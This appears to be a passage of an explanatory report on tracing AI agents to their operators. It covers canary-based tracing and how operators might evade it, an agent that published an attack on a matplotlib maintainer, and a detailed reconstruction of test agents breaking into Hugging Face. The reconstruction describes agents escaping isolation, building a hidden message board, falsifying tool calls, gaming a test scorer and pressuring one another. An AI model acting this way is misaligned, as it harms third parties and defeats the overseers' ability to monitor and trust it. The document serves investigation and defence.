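The narrow time window keeps the search small and excludes anyone who comes across the reference later.

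This case is easy because the agent answers messages. When an agent doesn't, the authority has to guess where it will go next and plant canaries there, which are files or pages that report when something opens them. The time of that opening can then be used in the search. An agent that harasses one person keeps returning to the same place, and one that works through a company's staff list will probably contact the next name on it. An agent that only has a preferred type of target is the hardest to predict.

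Chocron and colleagues argue that fingerprints and watermarks can't trace an agent to its operator, because they are read from the agent's output and at best identify the model, which many accounts share. They conclude that the authority has to send a signal into the agent. This conclusion seems too strong for agents that publish long texts. A vendor could search its logs for sentences from a published article, much as it searches for a canary, provided the operator hadn't reworded them. This search would work badly for a short command that many agents might issue.

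### Two kinds of canary and a matching rule

The order reference is a lexical canary, a string that the vendor finds by searching for an exact match. A lexical canary can be random text or a passage that the agent is already known to have read, as long as the passage is long enough to be unique within the time window.

A semantic canary is a feature of meaning, style or structure, and the vendor needs a trained classifier to detect it. The officer might give oddly exact figures in every message, or keep conceding a point and then reversing it. On a website, it could be the page's apparent purpose, such as a hobby or a charity. Such features are more likely than an exact string to survive rewording.

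A single random string is enough of a canary unless the operator is trying to avoid a trace. Such an operator may filter or reword incoming text before the model reads it, so the authority uses several canaries at once and prefers content that the agent needs for its task. For example, a hacking agent needs the names of the files it is looking for, so an operator who strips them out also disables the agent.

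Under the matching rule, the authority lists *n* possible canaries and places *k* of them, chosen at random. The vendor reports any session in which it finds at least *m* of those *k*.

Suppose the list has ten canaries, the authority places four, and the vendor needs to find two. An operator who knows the list but not which four the authority chose has to remove at least three of the four to escape. If the operator removes three of the ten at random, the chance that all three are among the authority's four is 4 in 120, or 3%. Removing five raises the chance of escape to 26%, and removing seven raises it to 67%, but each further removal also takes away something the agent may need.

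The calculation assumes that the operator removes some types of content completely and leaves the rest unchanged. An operator who rewords everything may weaken every canary a little, and only experiments can show how many survive.

### What the experiments found

Chocron and colleagues tested communication, web and cyber settings. For communication, they used Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, to write artificial chats and forum threads covering 21 harmless and 21 malicious scenarios. For the web, they put canaries into 10,000 pages from a public archive and processed the pages as web agents commonly do. Only the cyber setting used a working agent, which ran on Qwen 3.5-9B, another small open model. The agent had 16 tools and tried to break into 15 purpose-built websites to find a hidden string.

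Lexical canaries worked almost perfectly in conversations that reached the model unchanged. When a second model reworded the messages first, only about a fifth survived in the main results, though an appendix gives a figure of around 60%. On web pages, canaries in the visible text did well, with each type surviving more than 60% of the time even when a language model decided which parts of the page to keep. Routine processing often removed canaries hidden in the page's code, even though no one was trying to remove them.

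Semantic canaries did better against rewording. The table shows the share of marked sessions that the vendor would find and the share of unrelated sessions that it would report by mistake.

| Setting | Placed / needed | Found, no resistance | Found, with rewording | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 20 / 7 | About 100% | Over 97% | About 1% |
| Web pages | 5 / 3 | Nearly 100% | 82% | None in about 7,000 pages |
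| Break-ins | 5 / 1 | 100% | 100% | Near zero |
| Break-ins, revised experiment | 7 / 5 | 100% | 84–97% | 3.8% |

Forum threads were harder to identify than chats because they are longer, so unrelated threads contain more chance matches. Keeping false matches to 1% meant requiring 13 of the 20 canaries, which found only 73% of marked threads. The chat result is also less practical than it looks, because the authority's side sent only six messages per chat, and fitting 20 habits of style into so few might well make a human scammer suspicious.

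The last row comes from a revised version of the paper, which also tested operators who knew the list of possible canaries. The 84% is for those operators, and the 97% is for operators who didn't know the list. In the revised chat experiment, which used 180,000 marked conversations, the vendor still found 92% against informed operators when the authority placed nine canaries and required two matches. The figure was 47% when the authority required four matches, and 20% when it placed three canaries and required two matches. Knowing the list therefore helps an operator considerably unless the authority places many canaries and requires only a few matches.

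In one experiment, an operator that tried to avoid a trace by hunting for lexical canaries cut its agent's success rate from 51% to 9%, and half or more of the canaries still got through in every position tested. Rewording pages to hide semantic canaries reduced success much less, from 42% to 31%. In the revised version, some of the differences were within the noise, and in one set of 28 runs the agent did slightly better with rewording (25%) than without (21%). The evidence for a large drop in success comes mainly from the lexical test with a small model. A more capable model might reword text with less damage, and Chocron and colleagues say that other model families need testing.

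### Searching a million sessions

A large vendor may have a million sessions in the time window, so a false-match rate of 1% would produce 10,000 innocent candidates, and 3.8% would produce 38,000. The web result is better, with no false matches in 7,000 pages, but the true rate could still be about 0.04%, or 400 in a million. Chocron and colleagues want the vendor to rank the candidates by how well they match and have staff review a short list, rather than impose penalties automatically.

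An authority that can reach the agent repeatedly could also place a fresh random selection each time and keep only the sessions that match every time. If each round matched 1% of innocent sessions and these chance matches were independent, three rounds would leave about one innocent session in a million. If the right session passed each round 97% of the time, it would pass all three about 91% of the time. In practice, some innocent users probably write in ways that match repeatedly, so the gain would be smaller. A random string avoids this problem because an unrelated session almost never contains it.

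Searching for exact strings should take little compute. Chocron and colleagues searched up to 13,000 sessions and found that matching tokens, the form in which vendors already store text, was about twice as fast as matching characters. The work grows with the number of sessions in the window, not the size of the whole log, and many machines can share it. They didn't test the search on millions of sessions.

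Semantic canaries may require a lot of storage. The chat classifier reads 6,656 numbers per token from inside the model. At two bytes per number, a 10,000-token conversation would take about 133 megabytes, compared with roughly 40 kilobytes for its text. The vendor would have to keep this data for every session until the window closed. The web classifier doesn't need it because it works on the text itself, though it still has to run on every session in the window.

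### When the conditions don't hold

The protocol depends on a vendor, so it can't trace an operator who runs an open model on private hardware. Both models in the communication and cyber tests are small enough to run this way. If the operator rents an open model from a hosting company, that company is the vendor and could run the search, but only if it takes part in the protocol and keeps logs.

Vendors don't always keep logs. Ezell and colleagues reported that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements under which the vendor normally stores nothing. A temporary log of a few hours might be enough, because the authority chooses when to place the canary. But the vendor would have to log those customers too, because it can't tell beforehand which session will contain the canary.

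Chocron and colleagues also assume that the vendor searches honestly and doesn't warn the operator. They argue that a vendor caught cheating would suffer legal and reputational harm. Their argument is reasonable when the operator is one customer among many. Vendors sometimes act against their own customers unprompted, as Anthropic did in the espionage campaign it reported in 2025. The incentive to be honest is weaker when the vendor is also the operator, as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face intrusion.

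The last condition is that the authority has a chance to place a canary where the agent will read it. An agent that finishes its attack in an hour may be gone before anyone files a report. The authority can then only search for text that the agent has already read, and it needs logs that go back that far. Placing canaries where an agent is expected to go next is largely untested, because the web experiment used prepared pages and didn't let agents choose their own route.

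Even a correct match identifies only an account. The account may be stolen or registered under a false name, so the police would still need payment records or other evidence to identify the person behind it.

### Privacy and misuse

Every trace involves searching the sessions of people who have done nothing wrong, possibly millions of them. An exact-string search reveals little about these people, but staff who review matches from a semantic search may read their conversations.

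The greater danger is a dishonest request. A government could put a canary on a dissident's website, ask vendors which accounts read it, and get a list of visitors who use AI assistants. Chocron and colleagues recognise that tracing could be used for surveillance or retaliation. As safeguards, they propose accepting requests only from registered authorities, logging every request for later audit, and having the vendor review each one before disclosing a name. These measures would probably stop a stalker posing as a victim, but they offer less protection against an authority whose government approves of the misuse.

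A match also proves only that a session contained the canary. Someone could forward the officer's text message to an innocent person's assistant within the time window, and that person's account would match too. The risk is lower when the authority sends the canary to the agent privately instead of posting it publicly.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

Without such a protocol, tracing depends on platform data, volunteers and sometimes the operator's decision to come forward. In February 2026 an account called "crabby-rathbun" on the code-sharing site GitHub proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The agent behind the account then published an article of about 1,100 words attacking him.

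At first, observers could tell only what kind of software the agent was running. On 12 February, Willison (2026) pointed to the crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on the account's profile as a sign of OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that Gruber and Hilgert studied. The agent's website did not help identify who ran it. Its *About MJ Rathbun* page presented the author as a scientific programmer with expertise in Python and Fortran.

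A volunteer then showed how to extract the account's activity from GitHub's public data. Shambaugh built on this in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into that period. The regular activity was good evidence of an automated agent, but it didn't identify an owner. The agent's own statements were confused, and one comment implied that it had deployed itself.

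Shambaugh publicly asked the owner to come forward, anonymously if they preferred, and suggested a way to prove they ran the agent. The owner would send him a unique key and then post the same key on one of the agent's accounts. This would show that they controlled the account without revealing their name.

The operator came forward six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also places this in mid-February and describes the operator as anonymous. Shambaugh reported in a later post that the operator called the project a social experiment. The agent ran in OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and switched between models from several vendors so that no single company would see everything it did. The operator claimed to have supervised it little, sending replies such as "you respond, dont ask me",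 and not to have read the article before it appeared.

| When | What was known about the operator | How |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Probably used OpenClaw | The account's public profile |
| The following days | Had left an agent running day and night | GitHub activity data |
| Six days after the attack | Said to have used an isolated machine and several vendors; no name | The operator's own account |
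| By 21 February | Had deleted the machine and its server | The agent's GitHub profile |

The claim to be the operator was fairly convincing. It appeared on the agent's blog, so its author had access to the site, and the personality file posted with it matched the one the agent had posted, apart from a few missing lines. But access to the blog doesn't prove the story is true. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a human had pretended to be an AI. The agent's long articles had appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them, and their style differed from the operator's. However, the operator was anonymous, could have sent the agent instructions at any time in those 59 hours, and had a motive to play down their part.

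The operator's machine held records that might have settled the matter, but the operator deleted both the virtual machine and the server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). Shambaugh had found some clues to the operator's location and background but chose not to publish them, to avoid a witch hunt.

### Would a canary have found the operator?

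The protocol suits this case quite well. The operator said the agent regularly checked GitHub for comments that mentioned it, so an authority could have posted a random string in a comment and expected the agent to read it soon. The agent kept running for days after the attack, long enough for several attempts. The operator didn't mention any filtering of incoming text.

Using several vendors would have slowed the trace but probably not prevented it. The authority would have had to ask each vendor, and the one whose model read the comment would have had a match. An agent normally sends the model its whole context with each call, so the vendor whose model wrote the article might also have had the operator's recent instructions. Those could have helped show whether the operator ordered the attack, which Shambaugh could only estimate.

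A public comment would have had other readers, though. Shambaugh was asking several chatbots to research the affair, and any that opened the page would have put the same string into a vendor's log, linked to his account. The police would have needed to record when the agent replied and compare that time with the time of each match.

An authority would also have had to make the request, because the proposed rules wouldn't have let Shambaugh make it as a private individual. That authority would have had to take a defamatory blog post seriously and act within days. Nobody could have promised him a result either, because until the operator described the set-up, the agent might have been running on an open model on someone's own computer.

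## How did investigators work out who did what in the Hugging Face intrusion?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It took a week after the break-in ended to discover that OpenAI's agents were behind it, and another five weeks to establish roughly which agents had done what. Three groups investigated, each with different records. Hugging Face had its own logs and some that the attackers left behind. OpenAI had its agents' transcripts and its server records, and METR and Redwood Research worked from data that OpenAI gave them.

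### One attacker, as the victim saw it

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an "autonomous agent framework" that carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated environments for running code). The company did not know which model the framework used, and wrongly suggested that it was either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safety rules or an open model that had none.

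Hugging Face followed with a longer post, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, in late July. The post's summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reports about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters between 9 and 13 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the actions took place on 11 July.

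Many of these records came from the attacker's side. The agents attacked Hugging Face from a sandbox they had taken over, which someone was renting from the cloud company Modal. While shutting the attack down, Hugging Face recovered some of the sandbox's logs and matched the commands in them to entries in its own. The 17,600 actions are only those it could recover, so the true total is probably higher.

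The summary calls the attacker "the agent". Adrien Carreira, who helped write the post, also spoke of a single agent in a 29 July article in Fortune (2026). This is understandable because, as with the shared account, many agents working through one sandbox with the same administrator rights can look like one. The clusters group actions rather than agents, so they don't help tell the agents apart.

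### How the two inquiries met

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the incident as a worried customer. OpenAI's technical report says the company asked on 17 July whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of a talk OpenAI gave in August, dates this contact to 16 July.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alarm about unusual requests in the company's research environment. Staff traced them to agents taking ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. Nothing yet pointed to Hugging Face. The connection emerged in the following steps:

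1. OpenAI's investigators found that agents had left a file on a public storage service, which the report calls Organization 1.
2. The file led them to one account on that service. It belonged to an outside user whose credentials had leaked online, and the agents had been using it to store data and tools.
3. Among the files from this account, the investigators found credentials for Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them.
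4. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to its own break-in.
5. Hugging Face also reported that the same storage account had appeared in its investigation, along with the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory, the server from which OpenAI's agents downloaded software packages.

OpenAI says only that the two replaced credentials made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident. That caution was reasonable because two separate intruders can steal the same password. The storage account had leaked credentials too, so someone else could have been using it. The hostname was probably the strongest of the three clues because it pointed to a particular company's server. An attacker could have planted it to mislead investigators, but that would not easily explain why credentials stolen by the same attacker were in files that OpenAI's agents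 had stored.

The credentials worked much like the canaries that Chocron and colleagues propose, except that nobody had planted them or was searching for them.

The discovery also depended on luck. OpenAI says the activity that set off the alarm on 19 July was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. If the agents had stopped when the attack ended, OpenAI might have made the connection much later, or not at all. It had missed an earlier chance on 27 June, when another alarm led staff to find that agents in an ExploitGym run were using Artifactory as a message board. The staff were advised that the run did not need to stop.

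OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The announcement identified the operator but not the specific agents that had taken part.

### From one attacker to about 700

The investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. METR's report describes tens of thousands of agents, each working on its own ExploitGym task. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a message board that one agent had started in Artifactory. They posted by creating folders and using the folder names as messages. About 700 later took part in the attack.

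About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, though METR could not rule out a few on other models. Sol seems to have been more common among the message board's users overall, since 122 of the 1,196 transcripts (about 10%) in the largest set from those users came from Sol agents.

These percentages count agents and don't measure how much harm each model did. OpenAI attributes the main chain of break-ins to the research model. But one Sol agent also ran code on a Hugging Face server, another copied part of a private dataset into a public one, and a third read ten protected rows of a dataset using a credential from the message board.

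The figure of 700 is based on a broad definition of participation. METR had an AI model search the transcripts for agents that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly in support of the attack, such as looking for exposed Hugging Face credentials. An agent that only looked for credentials therefore counts the same as one that ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

### Matching messages to transcripts

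To find out who had said what to whom, the investigators had to match the names on the message board, which the agents had chosen for themselves, with the transcripts of what each agent had done.

OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of about 1.2 million entries from the board. Nearly 1.05 million were fragments of files, because a folder name can hold only a short text and agents had to split anything longer. METR grouped the fragments into about 6,000 files. The copy also contained about 63,000 ordinary messages and a few thousand entries that the investigators thought were probably messages, for a total of over 70,000 messages and files.

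An agent posted a message by making a tool call that created a folder with the message as its name. For example, the first message on the main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", a request for help with a task that the agent thought was impossible. The transcript of the agent that posted it should contain the call that created the folder. If another agent's transcript contains a call that listed the folders, and the name appears in the result, that agent was shown the message. The investigators used such matches to identify both writers and readers.

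This method works only if the right transcripts are in the collection, and at first most of them weren't. By the second visit the investigators had about 285, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of known steps in the attack. They drew 100 messages at random and tried to identify who wrote each one. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators identified the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages clearly about the attack and estimated that the collection held roughly 30% of the activity.

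OpenAI then searched for every transcript from the relevant dates that mentioned the board's address. This produced the set of 1,196, which overlapped with the earlier one and brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators repeated the test with 100 new messages:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the exact action that posted the message | 93 |
| Found the likely author but not the action | 6 |
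| Found no author | 1 |

In several of the six cases, the transcript ended before the agent posted the message. In others, OpenAI's system had reset the agent's container, the isolated environment it worked in, and part of the agent's record was lost, along with its memory of that period. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it could see messages it did not remember sending.

The result supports METR's estimate that its collection covers the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. However, finding 99 authors out of 100 is also statistically compatible with a true share slightly under 95%. The test can't detect agents that joined the attack without using the board, because both the messages and the transcripts were selected through the board.

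The larger collection corrected some mistakes. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was part of an agent's name. They also didn't discover the falsified tool calls until then. The first selection had been of some use, but choosing transcripts by the known steps of an attack is a poor way to find out what else happened. The random sample of messages exposed the gap because it didn't depend on what OpenAI already knew.

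### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but none for the actions in between. Agents sometimes learned the time, for instance by running a command that prints the date or by receiving a dated reply from a website. The investigators used these times as fixed points and spread the other steps evenly between them. If an agent saw 09:00 at step 200 and 09:30 at step 260, they would estimate that an action at step 220 happened at 09:10.

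To test the method, investigators hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the estimate with the known time. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test was easier than estimating unknown times, because known times tend to cluster and most of the hidden ones had close neighbours.

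OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The investigators' times were right to within a few seconds for the ten actions that were fixed points, and their estimates were right to within a few minutes for the ten that lay between fixed points.

METR's and OpenAI's reports give similar times for three major events. METR dates the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials to about 09:40 on 10 July, and OpenAI to 09:41. They put the first theft of data from a Hugging Face server at about 04:40 and 04:38 on 11 July, respectively, and the first command run on one at about 16:00 and 16:07. These matches are encouraging, but METR relied on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines for some technical details, so they may not be fully independent.

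Timing errors of a few minutes hardly matter for a sequence that lasted days, but they matter more when several agents made the same discovery at nearly the same time. For example, METR couldn't be sure whether three agents had falsified a tool call before the agent whose method spread, or whether METR's estimated times were wrong.

### Names and orders

With the messages matched and dated, METR could name the agents behind the main steps (all times are in UTC):

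| Time | Act | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | Posts the first message on the main board | PHASEONE10841 |
| 9 July, about 08:00 | Finds a restricted dataset and thinks of asking the board for Hugging Face credentials | PHASEONE10841 |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | Finds working credentials and posts them | 38148c, probably on an assignment from MARB051 |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | Gets a Hugging Face server to disclose private data | 38148c |
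| Soon afterwards | Reproduces the method and posts it for others | CURRENT |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | Runs the first command on a Hugging Face server | JAN183411 |

The question "which agent broke into Hugging Face?" has several reasonable answers. JAN183411 was the first to run commands there, but 38148c had already got data out, and hundreds of other agents worked on the attack.

The agents' names are weak evidence of who did what. Agents often took them from their task numbers, so those with the same task had similar names, such as 23619B and 23619E. Logins could not identify them either. OpenAI had originally given agents a shared credential for Artifactory. It removed this in early July, but Willison notes that the new message board required no login at all, so anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another.

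Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 of them had published keys and signed 429 messages, less than 1% of those on the board. Signatures could show that two messages came from the same key holder, but nothing tied a key to a particular run. METR was not confident that a name usually referred to one agent until it could trace almost any message to a transcript.

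Actions are harder to attribute when agents delegate work. On 9 July, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and handed over its work. The new agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 runs the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

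Most of the assignments this agent sent were about ways to fool the test's automated scorer. It sent some related to Hugging Face once the attack was under way, but the main coordinators were other agents, including JAN183411 and one called LILY. The nine runs show how far this agent's instructions spread, but they don't show how much of the intrusion it caused.

Agents did not join only because another agent told them to. METR had an AI model examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that almost all of them hoped to learn about the scorer, while only 25 joined even partly because of a direct assignment or division of labour. Some agents did give in to pressure. One had promised to risk its own task in an experiment, then tried to put it off. After another agent urged it to keep its word, it appears to have decided to go ahead.

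Agents can also build on each other's work without exchanging messages. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. They used these to regain administrator access to Artifactory, though no one had assigned them to do so.

### Using AI to investigate AI

Both Hugging Face and METR had far more material than people could read. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own servers. Hugging Face says this let it do in hours what usually takes days, without sending the stolen credentials outside the company.

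METR and Redwood had the same trouble with filters until OpenAI gave them a version without them. They used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. Their AI analysts searched all the transcripts 12 times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, and wrote well over a thousand pages.

The AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data when it drew a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to side with the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described the change as a harmless test. The analyst didn't make clear that this description was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh,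 because other agents on the board had approved the change.

The analysts also had a conflict of interest, because they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR saw no sign that they had lied, but was not confident it would have noticed. Running a second set of analysts on another company's model would have been a useful check, at least on the most important figures, such as the count of 700 participants.

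The matching of messages to transcripts is probably more reliable than the findings about motives. An investigator can check whether a tool call created a folder with the right name, but must interpret pages of terse reasoning to decide why an agent joined. METR says it did not have time to check the motives carefully.

### Gaps in the independent investigation

OpenAI let METR examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July were out of scope, and so were any attacks on other companies that didn't help them reach Hugging Face.

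Some activity was missing even within those dates. METR estimates that resets erased 3–4% of what agents did after finding the board, and some transcripts end too early. Agents also used other channels, including a second message board and files on outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through Artifactory, which METR found plausible but did not check carefully. METR could not explain why many agents, including all the most important coordinators of the attack, had stopped running by early on 12 July.

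OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. It limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from over 100 in METR's private version, and withheld details about the resets. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except in a few places it points out. It also admits that concern about discouraging companies from allowing such investigations affected some of its wording.

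Finally, the investigators couldn't run the research model, because OpenAI had shut it down after the incident. They could read what an agent had done, but they couldn't remove a particular message and rerun the agent to see whether it would still have joined the attack.

### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI and METR published their reports on the same day, 26 August. METR had not seen OpenAI's beforehand and did not check its claims. The two agree on the broad course of events but differ on several points:

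| Subject | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to 20 July | 26 June to 13 July |
| Actors | Mostly identified by model | Often identified by agent |
| Main motive | To find solutions to the test | To learn how the scorer worked |
| Credentials found on 10 July | 14 | 2 |
| First message on the main board | 8 July, 16:01 | 8 July, about 23:00 |
| Tampering with transcripts | No effect on the logs that graders and monitors see | False tool calls in some transcripts |

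OpenAI and METR identify actors differently because they have different purposes. OpenAI wants to fix its models and security, so it often needs to know only that "an internal-only research agent" did something. METR was studying how agents worked together, so it had to tell one from another.

The disagreement about motive is more substantial. Hugging Face had also inferred, from the outside, that the attacker wanted to steal solutions. In METR's sample of 100 agents, about 60% were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or other agents' transcripts. Many already believed their task had no legitimate solution, which makes METR's explanation plausible. But the sample covers only one hour of the attack, and METR concedes the two motives were often hard to separate.

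OpenAI is probably right about the number of credentials. METR added that episode after it had lost access to the data, and the agent mentioned "multiple accounts" in its message.

The reports' start times for the message board differ by seven hours, possibly because the reports count different things as messages. According to METR, PHASEONE10841 made some test folders about seven hours before it asked for help, so OpenAI may have dated the board from the first test.

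METR's and OpenAI's statements about tampering may refer to different records. METR found the false tool calls in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it, while OpenAI refers to the logs that its graders and monitors used. If these are the same records, the statements conflict, and neither report resolves this.

The main public account of events after 13 July is OpenAI's own. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to help validate its key findings, but METR did not examine that period.

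## How sure must an attribution be, and who should make it?

OpenAI announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, so nobody had to prove it. Most attackers don't confess, so someone has to decide whether the evidence justifies an accusation. Governments and security companies have argued about that decision for decades, mostly over hacking by spies and criminals. They use much the same evidence as is available in incidents with agents (logs, tools, servers and working habits), and in some cases several intruders shared a network or a set of tools.

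### A matter of degree

People often treat attribution as a technical problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argue that it comes in degrees and takes place on three levels:

| Level | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | How did the intruders get in, and what did they do? | Code, logs, addresses |
| Operational | What kind of operation was it, and what did it require? | Earlier campaigns, the skills and preparation needed, the political context |
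| Strategic | Who is responsible, and why? | Findings from the other two levels, other intelligence, judgment |

Certainty usually falls from the first level to the third, as it did with Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Its code showed detailed knowledge of one model of centrifuge. On the operational level, the attackers would have needed centrifuges of that model for testing, which ruled out all but a few governments. The code alone couldn't show which of them was responsible.

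Investigators need sources beyond the victim's logs to answer the strategic question. After intruders got into US defence networks in the late 1990s, investigators used intercepted communications and human sources, and searched old aerial images of suspect buildings for new communications equipment. Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states have enough sources to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. Even states depend on skilled staff, enough time and mistakes by the attacker. Governments may have to respond to political events before an investigation is finished, so they also decide when an attribution is good enough to act on.

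### What "high confidence" means

Intelligence agencies rate both the probability of a judgment and the quality of the evidence behind it, and the two ratings are easy to confuse. Words such as "likely" and "almost certainly" express the probability, while a confidence level describes the quality of the evidence.

The security company Sophos uses definitions close to those of US intelligence. High confidence requires consistent reporting from several sources, few gaps and assumptions, a low potential for deception, and serious consideration of alternatives. Sophos warns that even high-confidence judgments can be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but lacks the quality or corroboration needed for high confidence.

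*HANSARD*'s grades, E0 to E3, depend on how investigators collected the evidence. Outsiders can check that, but they can't check a confidence level, which is the analysts' own assessment, without seeing the evidence. However, hardly any published attribution of a cyber-attack would be graded above E0.

How sure an investigator needs to be depends on what will follow. Suppose that acting against the wrong party costs W, and failing to act against the right one costs F. If p is the probability that the suspect did it, acting makes sense when p × F is greater than (1 − p) × W, or in other words when

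p > W ÷ (W + F).

If the online shop pauses Cleaner by mistake, it may lose $1,000 of work, whereas leaving a faulty Cleaner running may cost it $19,000. It should therefore pause Cleaner if the probability that it is faulty is above 1,000 ÷ 20,000, or 5%. The threshold for publicly blaming the contractor who set up the agents would be 90% if a false accusation would cost $90,000 and withholding a true one would cost $10,000.

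Nobody knows exactly how large such losses are, and Rid and Buchanan warn against false precision in mathematical models of cyber conflict. The calculation still explains why the same evidence can justify a pause but not an accusation.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics object first to secret evidence. In December 2016 the US government published a report on Russian hacking of the Democratic Party. It contained malware samples but, according to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, offered little forensic evidence that Russia was responsible. A fuller assessment in January 2017 relied on classified intelligence, which the government withheld to protect its sources.

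The accusers also have their own interests. Governments accuse their rivals, and security companies gain publicity from dramatic discoveries. Bias can affect honest investigators too. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials who trace an attack to local Shia activists and then assume, without enough evidence, that Iran gave the orders.

Attribution has no common standard of proof. Security companies use different methods to decide which intrusions belong to one campaign, so they can disagree about how many attackers there are. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) adds that naming the party ultimately responsible raises legal and political questions as well as factual ones. *Cyberspace's Other Attribution Problem* (Brake) points out that a government that has solved the technical problem may still have to persuade its allies.

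Rid and Buchanan accept part of this criticism. They want governments to publish more so that outsiders can check and add to the findings, and other potential victims can protect themselves. But publishing also warns the attackers. The people behind one spying operation, Careto, dismantled it within an hour of a public report. Rid and Buchanan still leave governments to decide how much proof is enough, which many sceptics object to.

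### Two groups in one network

The Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the US Democratic Party, called in the security firm CrowdStrike on 30 April 2016. CrowdStrike (2020) has republished its original findings with answers to later questions. It found two intruders, which it knew from earlier cases as Cozy Bear and Fancy Bear:

| Evidence | Cozy Bear | Fancy Bear |
|---|---|---|
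| First known entry | Summer 2015 | April 2016 |
| Main tools | SeaDaddy and a hidden PowerShell command | X-Agent and X-Tunnel |
| Published addresses of control servers | Four | Three others |

One organisation could have used two sets of tools, so these differences don't prove there were two groups. The intruders also broke into the same machines and separately stole the same passwords, which is stronger evidence because a team sharing its results would have had little reason to do this. CrowdStrike saw no sign that either group knew about the other, and thought this fitted the rivalry between Russia's intelligence agencies.

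The evidence that there were two groups came from the DNC's own machines. The link to Russia depended more on comparisons with earlier intrusions and on the groups' choice of targets, so CrowdStrike was more careful about it in its 2016 post. It described the groups as "believed to be closely linked" to Russian intelligence, and suggested that Fancy Bear's targets might point to the military agency, the GRU. A CrowdStrike executive later told Congress that the company had "a high degree of confidence" that the Russian government was responsible.

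This method would be less useful for telling agents apart in a shared environment, because they often use the same tools and servers. Duplicated work would suggest that two agents weren't sharing notes, but it wouldn't show that they had different operators.

### A planted fingerprint

In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted computers at the Winter Olympics in South Korea. The part that erased files resembled earlier malware from Lazarus, a group with links to North Korea. The best evidence for a connection was the "Rich header", a list of the tools used to build a program, which Microsoft's software adds to most programs. Olympic Destroyer's was identical to one in a Lazarus program.

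The security company Kaspersky showed that somebody had copied the program's header. The header indicated that the program had been built with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming tools. But the program referred to a Windows file that didn't exist when that version came out, and its start-up code could only have come from Visual Studio 2010. A nearly identical program built with the 2010 tools had a completely different header.

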